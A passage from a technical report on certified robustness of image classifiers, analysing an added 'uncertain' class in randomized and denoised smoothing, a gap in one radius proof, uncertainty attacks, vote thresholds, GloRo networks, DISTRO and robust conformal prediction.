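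## Adding an uncertain class to the vote

Däubener and colleagues add "uncertain" as a possible output. Their base classifier computes an uncertainty score for every noisy copy of the image. If the score is below a threshold, the copy counts as a vote for its top label, as before. Otherwise it counts as a vote for "uncertain". The smoothed classifier g returns the output with the most votes, which can now be "uncertain".

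The score can come from the entropy, the top probability, or the margin, which is the gap between the two highest probabilities. The classifier computes these probabilities anyway, so adding the uncertain class needs almost no extra compute and no retraining. The method could also work with a paid service that returns only its top two labels and their scores.

In the cat and dog example, suppose any denoised copy between −0.9 and 0.9 votes for "uncertain". Then "uncertain" narrowly beats "dog" at the foreign input 0.3, and it wins at every input within about 0.31 of the midpoint. Adding more noisy copies doesn't shrink this zone, though it does shrink the zone where PREDICT abstains.

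The input 4 still gets the label "dog", because its denoised copies leave the classifier nothing to be uncertain about.

### A radius for each kind of change

An attacker can now move an image from one label to another, or from a label to "uncertain". Däubener and colleagues define a radius for each case. Write p_U for the share of "uncertain" and p_B for the share of A's strongest rival among the ordinary labels. The first radius, R_CC (for "consistent and confident"), is the distance within which g keeps returning label A:

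R_CC = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(max(p_B, p_U))).

This is the theorem of Cohen and colleagues with "uncertain" treated as one more label, so it needs no new proof. The second radius, R_NCL (for "no confident label change"), pools the votes for A with those for "uncertain":

R_NCL = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A + p_U) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Däubener and colleagues present it as the distance within which g returns either A or "uncertain", but never another label.

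The real dog at 1 gets 89.7% of its votes for "dog", 10.0% for "uncertain" and 0.3% for "cat". Without the uncertain class, its radius R was 1. With the class, R_CC is 0.64 and R_NCL is 1.37. A smaller change is now enough to stop g from returning "dog", but it should take a larger one to make g return "cat".

R_CC can also be larger than R, even though A has gained a rival and can only have lost votes. This can happen because the radius depends on A's strongest rival, which may also lose votes to the uncertain class. The table shows three cases.

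| Shares without the class (A / B) | Shares with it (A / uncertain / B) | R | R_CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.55 / 0.25 / 0.20 | 0.25σ | 0.40σ |
| 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.60 / 0.40 / 0 | 0.25σ | 0.25σ |
| 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.90 / 0.07 / 0.03 | 1.64σ | 1.38σ |

In the first case, A loses 0.05 and B loses 0.20, and neither remaining rival has as many votes as B had. In the second, the threshold removes every vote for B and none for A, but "uncertain" replaces B as a rival of the same size. Sample rejection would have greatly enlarged the radius here, because it discards those copies instead of counting them for a rival. In the third case, A starts with nearly all the votes, where Φ⁻¹ is steep, so losing even 0.05 shrinks the radius more than weakening B enlarges it.

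Däubener and colleagues conclude that the best uncertainty measure would be asymmetric, staying low on A's side of a decision boundary and rising on the other side. They note that nobody has yet explored how to train a network to behave this way.

### A gap in the proof of R_NCL

R_CC follows directly from the original theorem, but R_NCL does not, and its guarantee is false for the classifier that Däubener and colleagues define. The counterexample below is original to this report.

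Their proof repeats the original argument with A and "uncertain" pooled into a single output. It correctly shows that the pooled share stays above B's share at every distance below R_NCL. But g counts A and "uncertain" separately and returns the output with the most votes, so B can win even when the two together have more votes than B.

Take σ = 1 and a base classifier that divides the space into three bands. From left to right, they are A, "uncertain" and B, and they hold 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35 of the probability around the image. The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so this arrangement is allowed. R_NCL is then

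½(Φ⁻¹(0.65) − Φ⁻¹(0.35)) = 0.385.

The table shows what happens as the image moves towards B.

| Distance moved | A | Uncertain | B | Most votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 | A |
| 0.066 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.37 | A and B tie |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.47 | B |
| 0.385 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.50 | B |

After a move of 0.3, well inside the supposed radius, g returns B. The combined share of A and "uncertain" still exceeds B's, 0.53 to 0.47, as the proof requires. But g changed from A to B at 0.066, about a sixth of the supposed radius, without returning "uncertain" in between.

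The same problem occurs in any arrangement of this kind where A and "uncertain" both have votes. At R_NCL, B has as many votes as the other two together, so it has more than either alone and must have taken the lead a little earlier. How much earlier depends on the width of the uncertain band. In the cat and dog example, the band is about 1.5σ wide and the error is small. R_NCL for the real dog is 1.37, and g starts to return "cat" at about 1.31. In the counterexample, the band is only about 0.64σ wide, too narrow for "uncertain" ever to win.

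A smaller radius is valid without changing the classifier. As long as A has more votes than every other ordinary label, the winner can only be A or "uncertain". The theorem guarantees this within

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

which ignores the uncertain votes. Discarding the uncertain copies before the vote, as in sample rejection, would give the same radius. For shares of 0.7 for A, 0.2 for "uncertain" and 0.1 for B, it is 0.90σ, compared with 1.28σ for R_NCL. In the counterexample it is 0.066, exactly where B takes over.

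Däubener and colleagues posted their paper in October 2024, and no corrected version seems to have appeared since.

### Returning a label only with more than half the vote

The full R_NCL becomes valid if the classifier returns a label only when that label has more than half of all the votes, and returns "uncertain" otherwise. Within R_NCL, B has fewer votes than A and "uncertain" combined. Each copy votes only once, so B must have less than half of the votes and the classifier can't return it. Every ordinary label other than A and B starts with at most B's share, so the same limit applies to those labels.

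*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) had already used a threshold of at least one half to label individual pixels.

In the counterexample, the new rule returns "uncertain" from the start because A has only 0.40 of the vote. B reaches half the vote at a radius of 0.385, which equals R_NCL.

The rule must apply to every image the classifier receives, including altered ones, so checking that A has a majority on the original image isn't enough. With shares of 0.60 for A, 0.20 for "uncertain" and 0.20 for B, A has a majority and R_NCL is 0.84σ. But if the classifier keeps returning whichever output has the most votes, an attacker may be able to switch it to B just beyond 0.55σ.

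With many labels, the rule guarantees more than R_NCL. B's probability can't reach one half within a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(p_B), which is never smaller than R_NCL. Suppose A has probability 0.55, "uncertain" has 0.15, B has 0.10 and several weaker labels share the remaining 0.20. Then R_NCL is 0.90σ, but no label other than A can win a majority within 1.28σ.

The repair shortens the distance within which the label is sure to stay the same. A must now keep a majority rather than just a lead, so that distance becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For the 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 vote, it falls from an R_CC of 0.68σ to 0.52σ.

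The repair also changes what "uncertain" means. An image with 45% of its votes for "cat", 45% for "dog" and 10% for "uncertain" now gets the answer "uncertain", although the classifier was confident about 90% of the copies. The original system handled such disagreement between known labels by statistical abstention. To distinguish this disagreement from the classifier's own uncertainty, an operator could return "no majority" in such cases and reserve "uncertain" for images where "uncertain" gets the most votes. The guarantee against other labels would still hold.

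### What the class costs on familiar images

Däubener and colleagues tested nine existing settings without retraining any model. Six used networks trained on noisy images, some of them also on adversarial examples. The other three used the diffusion-based form of denoised smoothing that Carlini and colleagues introduced. Two of these used CIFAR-10 and a small classifier trained with confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), which teaches a network to become less confident as an image moves towards an adversarial example. The third combined an ImageNet diffusion model with a vision transformer (ViT). Denoised smoothing can therefore include an uncertain class, so omitting it is a design choice.

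They set each threshold so that adding the uncertain class lowered accuracy on a separate validation set by at most 1%. The drop could still be larger on the test images. With the margin as the measure, the transformer's accuracy fell from 63.7% to 62.0%.

The thresholds can be low. For the transformer, the top-probability rule counted a copy as uncertain only if its highest probability was at most 0.16. If the classifier gave "lampshade" a probability of 0.35 on every noisy copy of the chest X-ray, they would all count as confident votes for it. Under the margin rule the threshold was 0.047, so the same copies would count as votes for "uncertain" only if a second label had a probability of at least about 0.30. Both thresholds suit a classifier that spreads its probability over a thousand labels, but they allow confident votes for answers that most people would call guesses.

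Unlike CERTIFY, the sampling procedure uses 1,000 noisy copies, rather than 100, to identify both the leading output and the runner-up. If the leader isn't clear, the program abstains, so statistical abstention remains alongside the uncertain class. If the runner-up is also clear, the program uses fresh copies to bound the two outputs' vote shares separately. Otherwise, it assigns all the remaining votes to one other output, as CERTIFY does. The runner-up was clear in only about 30% of cases.

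This procedure has a small statistical flaw. The proof accounts for errors in the bounds but not for the chance that the first sample picked the wrong runner-up. The chance of a false radius therefore seems to be at most 0.2%, not the stated 0.1%.

The next table gives the average change per image in each radius, compared with R.

| System | R_CC, entropy | R_NCL, entropy | R_CC, margin | R_NCL, margin |
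|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoised CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | −10.80% | +6.36% | −14.38% | +15.52% |
| Denoised CIFAR-10, σ = 0.3 | −8.60% | +13.67% | −11.75% | +20.93% |
| Denoised ImageNet transformer, σ = 0.5 | −1.31% | +2.97% | −1.40% | +13.23% |
| Noise-trained CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | −2.67% | +3.86% | −9.0% | +14.27% |
| Noise-trained ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | +0.49% | +1.56% | −3.74% | +9.57% |

The margin produced the largest increases in R_NCL. On one denoised CIFAR-10 system, R_NCL rose by 20.93%, the figure Däubener and colleagues give in their abstract, but R_CC fell by 11.75%. The trade-off was better for the transformer, where R_NCL rose by 13.23% and R_CC fell by 1.40%.

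These gains need some care because, for the classifier the paper defines, the R_NCL figures are values of a formula, not proven radii. They become valid radii if the operator adopts the more-than-half rule. For images without a clear runner-up, the rule would not lower the reported R_CC, because crediting all other votes to one rival already requires A to have a majority.

An increase in R_NCL is also little evidence by itself that a classifier has improved. As long as A stays in the lead, changing any votes to "uncertain" can't lower R_NCL. Suppose a classifier labels a random 20% of all copies "uncertain". A vote of 0.8 to 0.2 becomes 0.64 for A, 0.20 for "uncertain" and 0.16 for B. R_NCL rises by 18%, but R_CC falls by 29%. A still wins, so accuracy on such images doesn't fall. The transformer's R_CC falls far less than in this random example, so its uncertain votes probably replace mostly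 votes for wrong labels. As Däubener and colleagues point out, a classifier that was uncertain about everything would have the highest possible R_NCL and no accuracy.

Averaging relative changes gives a lot of weight to images with small radii, where a tiny absolute gain can be a large percentage. Certified accuracy doesn't have this problem, and with entropy as the measure it moves much less in the favourable direction:

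| System | Radius | Accuracy by R_CC | Accuracy by R | Accuracy by R_NCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoised CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.4 | 44.11% | 47.78% | 48.78% |
| Denoised CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.8 | 14.00% | 23.67% | 24.44% |
| Denoised ImageNet transformer, σ = 0.5 | 0.4 | 49.4% | 50.2% | 50.6% |
| Denoised ImageNet transformer, σ = 0.5 | 0.8 | 38.2% | 38.5% | 38.8% |

At radius 0.8, adding an uncertain class improves the denoised CIFAR-10 system's result by less than one percentage point if only changes to another label count as failures. If changes to "uncertain" also count, the result falls by almost ten points. For the transformer, both effects are well under one point.

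The uncertain class affects the two systems differently because it receives votes on far more images in one than in the other. For 69% of the transformer's correctly labelled images, adding the class left R_CC equal to R. Däubener and colleagues found that almost no noisy copies of such images had voted "uncertain". On the denoised CIFAR-10 system at σ = 0.3, R_CC was unchanged for only 4% of the images, smaller for 87% and larger for 8%. CCAT trains this system's classifier to lose confidence quickly, so nearly every image gets some uncertain votes. The gap in the proof therefore matters most for this system, because R_NCL and R agree when no copies vote "uncertain".

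Across all systems, "uncertain" was the runner-up for about a quarter of the images whose R_CC had shrunk and which had a clear runner-up. For those images, the smaller radius is a problem only if a move to "uncertain" is harmful.

### Telephones and keyboards

Däubener and colleagues also ran the only published test of the uncertain class on images from outside the training classes. They gave 200 CIFAR-100 pictures of telephones and keyboards to classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which has neither class. They compared how often "uncertain" received the most votes, the second most votes or none.

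On the foreign images, "uncertain" both won and came second more often, and more of these images had at least one uncertain vote. The main result uses the margin with a noise-trained network and no denoiser. Däubener and colleagues report similar results for their other CIFAR-10 systems, including the two with a diffusion model. They conclude that the uncertain class improves robustness to foreign inputs without any drawback.

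The experiment supports the direction of the effect but little else. Däubener and colleagues picked telephones and keyboards because they differ visibly from the CIFAR-10 classes, so images that look more like those classes may give weaker results. With 200 images, a measured share near one half has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. They report no AUC or similar detection score, so we can't compare the uncertain class with detectors based on reconstruction error. They also don't compare it with a simpler warning, such as a small vote share for the winning label in the original system, which it would have to outperform to justify an extra output.

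The evidence from ImageNet is weaker still. The foreign images came from ImageNet-O, a collection that earlier work had found difficult for detectors. The noise-trained networks treated these images almost exactly like familiar ones. Only the denoised transformer showed a difference, with more of the foreign images getting at least some uncertain votes, but a few such votes don't change the winner. Däubener and colleagues suggest that the noise may destroy the small details that make these images foreign.

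Another possible reason, in systems with a denoiser, is that entropy and margin respond to confusion between known classes, so they miss foreign images that the denoiser has already made to look like a known class, such as the input 4. None of these experiments shows how many real foreign images this affects.

### Attacks that aim for "uncertain"

An uncertain class gives attackers a new target. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification (2023)* describes overconfidence attacks, which lower the measured uncertainty and do the most harm on wrong predictions and inputs unlike the training data. It also describes underconfidence attacks, which raise uncertainty until the people or programs using the system start to disregard its answers.

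*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack called ACE that makes a classifier less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong, without changing any of its labels. The attack calculates which small change to the image would alter the confidence most and takes a step in the harmful direction. If the label changes, it tries again with a smaller step. In one example, the attack left the classifier more confident about a picture of binoculars it had mistaken for a tank than about a picture of a real tank.

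ACE needs to change an image only slightly, because it doesn't have to push the image across a decision boundary. Under the strongest version that Galil and El-Yaniv tested, about 20% of an ImageNet classifier's most confident predictions were wrong. The attack also worked on ensembles of networks and on a network trained specifically to reject doubtful inputs. Its main practical weakness is that the attacker must know the true labels.

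A company that monitors only its model's accuracy wouldn't notice such an attack. Galil and El-Yaniv describe a lender that approves only the applicants its model is most confident about. An attacker who shifts the confidence scores can make the lender approve bad loans without changing the model's accuracy. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks (2024)* describes the same danger for any classifier with a rejection option, since an attacker can make it reject correct answers and accept wrong ones.

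These attacks targeted networks without smoothing. For a smoothed classifier with an uncertain class, R_CC rules out successful underconfidence attacks within its radius, because g must keep returning the same label with confidence. R_NCL does not rule them out, even in its repaired form.

Neither radius covers an image initially classified as "uncertain", because Däubener and colleagues define both only for images with a confident label. They therefore leave out the overconfidence attack that matters most for foreign inputs, in which someone alters the X-ray slightly until g returns "lampshade". The smoothing theorem can cover this case because it applies to any output. If 60% of the copies vote "uncertain" and the leading label, "lampshade", gets 20%, "uncertain" keeps the most votes for any change smaller than 0.55σ. Under the more-than-half rule, no label can win for any change smaller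 than 0.84σ. An operator could compute these distances from the same votes, but nobody seems to have published them for foreign images.

### When "uncertain" counts as a failure

Däubener and colleagues illustrate why R_NCL matters with a self-driving car that confidently mistakes a stop sign for something else, which could cause a disaster. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, use traffic signs to argue that rejection can also do harm. If the car rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign, it may be unable to react properly, and a person may have to take over. An attacker who can cause rejections at will has therefore disrupted the service.

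Chen and colleagues criticise earlier studies for never counting the rejection of an altered image as an error, which can be misleading. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.4 per pixel value, CCAT, the training method behind the denoised CIFAR-10 systems above, scored 75.50% when rejecting an altered image counted as a success, and it rejected only 1.82% of unaltered images. But for 99.30% of the test images, Chen and colleagues found a change of at most 0.02 per pixel value that made the classifier reject the image. They tested CCAT without smoothing or a denoiser, so this figure doesn't carry over directly to the denoised systems, but it is consistent with the large drop in R_CC that Däubener and colleagues measured.

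Chen and colleagues propose that the penalty for a rejection should depend on how much the attacker changed the image. Rejecting an unaltered image carries the same penalty as a wrong label, and the penalty never increases as the change gets larger. In one version, the penalty falls linearly to zero at ε, the largest change the attacker can make, so a rejection after a change of ε/2 counts as half an error. In another, a rejection counts as a full error up to a chosen size of change and as no error beyond it.

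The second version corresponds closely to the two radii. It requires the correct label to stay in place under changes up to αε, where α is now a fraction between 0 and 1, not an error rate. Larger changes, up to ε, may produce "uncertain" but no wrong label. A correctly labelled image is guaranteed to meet this standard if its same-label radius is at least αε and its valid no-other-label radius is at least ε. When α = 1, only the same-label radius matters, because every move to "uncertain" counts as a failure. For a correctly labelled image, only the no-other-label radius matters when α = 0.

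With the 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 vote at σ = 0.5, under the more-than-half rule, the label stays the same within 0.26 and no other label can win within 0.64. Against an attacker who can make changes of up to 0.5, the image passes if the operator accepts "uncertain" after changes larger than 0.25, but fails if the operator requires the correct label up to 0.3.

A wider uncertain zone generally makes one requirement easier to meet and the other harder. Chen and colleagues prove this for two classes by taking an ordinary classifier and rejecting every input within a distance δε of its decision boundary. The resulting classifier meets the standard on at least as many images as the original labels correctly under changes of up to the larger of (α + δ)ε and (1 − δ)ε. With δ = 0.25 and α = 0.5, the original only needs to withstand changes of 0.75ε. With α = 1, it needs to withstand 1.25ε, which is more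 than the ε needed without rejection. They also prove that no method can improve on this bound in every case.

For the X-ray, a move to "uncertain" would usually be an improvement, since none of the labels is right. For a familiar image, it means someone has to look again, and how much this matters depends on how quickly that person can respond. An operator who can't tolerate many such interruptions needs a classifier whose uncertainty is stable under attack, which ordinary adversarial training doesn't ensure. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty (2026)* points out that such training can improve accuracy under attack while making uncertainty scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The paper proposes evidential adversarial training, which also penalises changes in the network's uncertainty when an attacker alters the image.

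## Other ways to flag a doubtful input

Denoised smoothing already computes the winning label's vote share, which can serve as a warning. An operator can withhold any label whose share is too low, without adding an output to the base classifier or retraining anything.

### A threshold on the vote share

The smoothed classifier can return a label only if that label's vote share is at least some threshold t above one half, and return "uncertain" otherwise. This is a stricter form of the more-than-half rule that makes R_NCL valid.

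Take an image with 90% of its votes for A and 10% for B, at σ = 0.5, and set t to 0.8. An attacker who wants the classifier to return B must raise B's share from 0.1 to 0.8. Φ⁻¹ of a vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so this takes a move of at least

σ(Φ⁻¹(0.8) − Φ⁻¹(0.1)) = 0.5 × (0.84 + 1.28) = 1.06.

Without the threshold, the certified radius is 0.64, because B only has to overtake A. With the threshold, A needs 80% of the vote to be returned, and its share can fall from 0.9 to 0.8 within a distance of 0.5 × (1.28 − 0.84) = 0.22. Beyond 0.22, an attacker may be able to force "uncertain", but a confident label change is possible only beyond 1.06. Raising the threshold t increases the distance needed for a confident label change by exactly as much as it reduces the distance needed to force "uncertain".

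An image initially classified as "uncertain" also has some protection. If its leading label has half the vote, an attacker must move the image by at least 0.42 before the classifier returns that label.

These distances assume we know the true vote shares, but a program has to estimate them. It should therefore return a label only if the lower confidence bound on that label's share exceeds 0.8. At an error rate of 0.001, that takes 92 votes out of 100, or about 8,125 out of 10,000. A label with a true share of 0.81 would usually fail this test with 10,000 copies and pass it with 100,000, so withholding it at 10,000 is statistical abstention. A label with a true share of 0.7 stays below the threshold however many copies the program draws.

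A higher vote threshold makes the classifier answer less often. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes the standard way to use a certificate, which is to trust the prediction if the certificate reaches a required radius r and abstain otherwise. For a smoothed classifier, requiring radius r is equivalent to setting a vote threshold of Φ(r/σ). The paper reports results for ImageNet images certified at σ = 0.5 with a diffusion denoiser and a large transformer, and these show how often the classifier would answer at each threshold.

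| Vote threshold | Images answered | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Minimum distance between images with different labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 91.8% | 59.4% | 32.4% | 0 |
| 0.69 | 79.0% | 55.2% | 23.7% | 0.50 |
| 0.78 | 73.4% | 53.3% | 20.1% | 0.76 |
| 0.84 | 68.4% | 51.6% | 16.8% | 1.00 |
| 0.93 | 59.8% | 48.2% | 11.6% | 1.50 |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.78 removes about 12 points of wrong answers and 6 points of right ones. The vote share is therefore useful for flagging wrong answers on familiar images, but it also flags many right ones. The accuracies are well below the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues reported at radius 0.5 with the same kind of pipeline, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the accuracies themselves.

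The last column follows from the same limit on vote shares. If the classifier returns A for one image, B has at most 1 − t of the vote on that image. B needs t of the vote to be returned for another image, so the two images must be at least 2σΦ⁻¹(t) apart.

### The same idea without noise

The GloRo networks in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) flag doubtful inputs without using noise or votes. They have an additional output, written ⊥, which they return whenever an input is too close to a boundary between two labels.

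The construction needs a Lipschitz constant for each output, which is an upper limit on how much that output can change per unit of distance. Write y_i for the network's output for label i, K_i for its Lipschitz constant, and j for the leading label. The value of the extra output is

y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (y_i + (K_i + K_j)ε).

This is the worst case for a change of size ε, in which the competing class's output rises by K_iε and the top class's falls by K_jε. If y_j is still larger than y_⊥, no change of that size can alter the label, so the network returns it. Otherwise it returns ⊥.

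Leino and colleagues call a classifier globally robust at distance ε if no two images within ε of each other get different ordinary labels. They prove that a classifier has this property if it rejects every input whose label might change within ε/2. The vote threshold works in the same way. At σ = 0.5, a threshold of 0.8 accepts only labels that are stable within 0.42, so accepted images with different labels are at least 0.84 apart. The formulas also match if we replace each output y_i with Φ⁻¹ of that label's vote share and each K_i with 1/σ, because the condition y_j > y_⊥ then requires the certified radius R to exceed ε.

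A GloRo network needs only one pass per image, and its guarantee has no sampling error. On MNIST, Leino and colleagues correctly classified 63% of the test images with a guarantee for changes of up to 1.58. Unlike denoised smoothing, the method needs a specially trained network, because the Lipschitz bounds of ordinary networks are too large to be useful.

During training, ⊥ is never the correct label, so the network learns to keep familiar images away from the boundaries. Leino and colleagues hope that only inputs unlike the data will get ⊥. This can work for inputs between the classes, but not for inputs beyond them. In the cat and dog example, let the output for "dog" be x and the output for "cat" be −x, with both Lipschitz constants equal to 1 and ε = 0.42. At the foreign input 4, "dog" has the value 4 and ⊥ has −4 + 0.84 = −3.16, so the network returns "dog" by a wide margin.

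The vote threshold also fails on the input 4. With t = 0.8, it withholds the label from every input within 0.42 of the midpoint, including the foreign input 0.3, which CERTIFY had certified as a dog. But the classifier labels nearly all noisy copies of the input 4 "dog", compared with 97.7% for the real dog, so any threshold high enough to reject the input 4 would also reject the real dog.

### A detector beside the classifier

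The vote share depends only on the denoised copies, so it can't reveal what the denoiser has changed. A separate detector can examine the image before denoising. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* proposes one such system, DISTRO, which combines a one-step diffusion denoiser, a classifier that receives the denoised image, and a discriminator that receives the original image and estimates how likely it is to be familiar.

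DISTRO combines their outputs by assuming that a foreign image carries no information about the labels. With K classes, it computes

P(label | image) = P(label | image, familiar) × P(familiar | image) + (1/K) × (1 − P(familiar | image)).

Suppose there are ten classes and the discriminator gives an image a 2% chance of being familiar. Even if the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 100%, the combined probability of "dog" is only 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98, or about 12%.

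This could help with inputs like 4. The paper multiplies a familiar image by larger and larger numbers, which moves it farther from the training data. The confidence of several standard detectors drops slightly and then becomes high again, while DISTRO's confidence falls towards 1/K. As the paper acknowledges, real images have a limited range of pixel values, so this property doesn't necessarily improve detection in practice.

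The discriminator has its own certificate, which limits how familiar an attacker can make a foreign image appear by changing each pixel value by up to 0.01. It was trained with interval bound propagation, which computes the range of outputs a network could produce from a range of pixel values. DISTRO takes both the discriminator and the formula from ProoD, an earlier system without a denoiser. In both systems, the classifier was also trained on unrelated images, a technique known as outlier exposure.

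The table shows how well three systems trained on CIFAR-10 separate familiar images from foreign ones, averaged over several foreign datasets. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| System | AUC, unaltered images | AUC under attack, 0.01 per pixel value | Guaranteed AUC, 0.01 per pixel value | Guaranteed AUC, Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure alone | 98.78% | 37.91% | 0% | 46.88% |
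| ProoD | 98.72% | 64.22% | 59.56% | 52.36% |
| DISTRO | 98.72% | 83.24% | 59.53% | 88.97% |

The denoiser neither helps nor harms detection on unaltered images. DISTRO does much better under attack, but the paper notes that a diffusion model's randomness makes standard attacks less effective, so a stronger attack might narrow the gap. The most striking difference is in the last column, where DISTRO scores 88.97% and ProoD 52.36%.

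This comparison leaves out plain denoised smoothing. The paper tests a denoiser and classifier without the discriminator, but only for accuracy on familiar images. That pair certified 82.26% of the CIFAR-10 test images at σ = 0.12, compared with 82.77% for DISTRO. In the last column of the table, adding a discriminator to outlier exposure gains about 5 points, and adding the denoiser gains another 37. Most of DISTRO's advantage therefore probably comes from the denoiser, and plain denoised smoothing might have scored nearly as well.

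### What the Euclidean figure guarantees

The 88.97% is also weaker evidence than its name suggests. Write p for the highest score that any label gets on average over the noisy copies. The paper proves that if p is above one half, no change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can raise the highest score above

√(2/π) Φ⁻¹(p) + p.

At p = 0.6 this bound is 0.80, which limits an attacker. But the bound passes 1 when p is about 0.66, and at p = 0.9 it is 1.92. The score is a probability and can't exceed 1, so for most confident predictions the bound doesn't limit an attacker.

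The paper nevertheless uses the bound as a detection score for both familiar and foreign images. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Because the bound rises with p, it ranks images in the same order as p does, except that all images with p at or below one half are tied. The 88.97% therefore measures how well p separates unaltered familiar images from unaltered foreign ones. A worst-case figure would compare the ordinary score of a familiar image with the highest score an attacker could give a foreign one. A foreign image with p above 0.66 would then have to count as a failure unless a tighter bound was available.

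The images tied at the bottom are a second problem. The theorem doesn't apply when p is at most one half, and the paper gives these images a score of 0, which is the most favourable value possible for the detector when the image is foreign. But the usual limit for smoothed classifiers also holds for average scores, and it allows p to rise to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ) after a change of size r. At σ = 0.12, a change of only 0.12 could raise p from 0.3 to 0.68 for a foreign image.

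The ordinary certificate still guarantees a stable label when p exceeds one half, and the new bound still limits the confidence when p is between 0.5 and about 0.66. These objections don't affect the discriminator's certificate for changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value, but its guaranteed AUC is only 59.53%, practically the same as ProoD's. It seems possible to get a sound Euclidean figure by fixing r in advance and applying the usual limit to every foreign image, whatever its p.

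When the images are unaltered, the scores of foreign images in DISTRO cluster near zero, while those of familiar images spread over larger values. This suggests that under light noise, no label clearly wins for many foreign images. But outlier exposure and the discriminator both push the scores of foreign images down, so the result may not hold for plain denoised smoothing. The scores also overlap so much that a cutoff that keeps 95% of the familiar images keeps about 68% of the foreign ones.

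### Returning several labels

A classifier can also flag a doubtful input by returning more than one label. Conformal prediction turns any classifier's scores into a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It uses labelled calibration images that the classifier has not trained on, and records the score of the correct label on each. With 99 calibration images and a target of 90%, the tenth-lowest of these scores becomes the cutoff. The set for a new image includes every label that scores at least that high.

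The guarantee holds for any classifier, though a bad one produces large sets. It requires only that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The score of the new image's correct label is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it falls below the cutoff at most 10% of the time.

When an image's votes split evenly between "cat" and "dog", a set containing both labels is more useful than "uncertain", because the user learns that the other labels are unlikely. But small adversarial changes can push the correct label out of the set, so recent methods add smoothing.

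*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) uses a separate vote for each label. A noisy copy votes for a label if the label's score on that copy exceeds a cutoff, so one copy may vote for several labels or for none. On clean images, a label might need votes from 60% of the copies to enter the set, with the cutoff chosen so that 90% of the correct labels enter. An attacker who moves the image by r can lower a share of 0.6 to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − r/σ), which is 0.40 for r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5. If the program accepts every label with votes from at least 40% of the copies, the attack can't remove a correct label that would have been in the clean image's set.

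This calculation is the same for every image, so the program does it once. The method allows for sampling error and produces small sets on CIFAR-10 from about 150 noisy copies per image, while its predecessor needed about 2,000.

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) reduces this to a single noisy copy. It bounds the probability that the set contains the correct label, rather than the vote on each image. If that probability is β on clean images, an attacker can lower it to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ). The bound applies to each image separately, and because it is a convex function of β, it also holds for the average over images. Guaranteeing 90% under attacks of size 0.25 at σ = 0.5 therefore requires a calibration target of Φ(1.28 + 0.5), or about 96.3%. For attacks of size 0.5, the target rises to 98.9%.

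Using only one copy per image makes large models practical. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested the method on denoised smoothing's usual combination of a diffusion model and a transformer. It processed 5,000 ImageNet images in 2 minutes and 46 seconds. The earlier method with 128 copies produces sets of similar size but took almost 6 hours.

Using a single draw of noise makes the answers less consistent, so the same image can get a noticeably different set the next time. The guarantee also holds only on average over the noise, and an attacker who knew the noise in advance could defeat it. With a thousand labels, sets can be small on average and still be useless. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that a method returning one label for half the images and all the labels for the rest has a larger average set size than one that always returns 100 labels, but is more useful. They therefore also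 count how many sets have only a few labels.

### Why the sets assume familiar images

No ImageNet label is correct for the chest X-ray, so no set of them can contain the correct label. The guarantee doesn't apply here, since it covers only images exchangeable with the labelled calibration images. The set might be large or empty, which would be a warning, but it might also contain only "lampshade". In the cat and dog example, the denoised copies of the input 4 are almost perfect dogs, so a confidence-based score would normally produce a set containing only "dog".

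Smoothing extends the guarantee only to small changes to an image from the right population. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski list this as a limitation, noting that robustness to input changes has not yet been connected to robustness to shifts in the data.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* uses conformal methods to replace most of the computation in certification with a test on one noisy copy of the input. The test approves a prediction if the classifier's confidence exceeds a calibrated cutoff. The guarantee is that for at most 5% of inputs, on average, an attack changes the label and the test still approves it. With the denoised transformer at radius 0.25, the test approved 58.6% of the images, while full certification covered 79.0%. At radius 0.5, the figures were 37.5% and 68.4%.

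Calibrating this test requires no correct labels, because the certificates concern only whether a prediction is stable. An operator whose users sometimes upload X-rays could therefore include X-rays among the calibration images. The guarantee would then hold on average over the actual mix of inputs, but not necessarily for X-rays alone. It would still cover only stability, so an X-ray consistently labeled "lampshade" would count as a success.

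### The price of refusing

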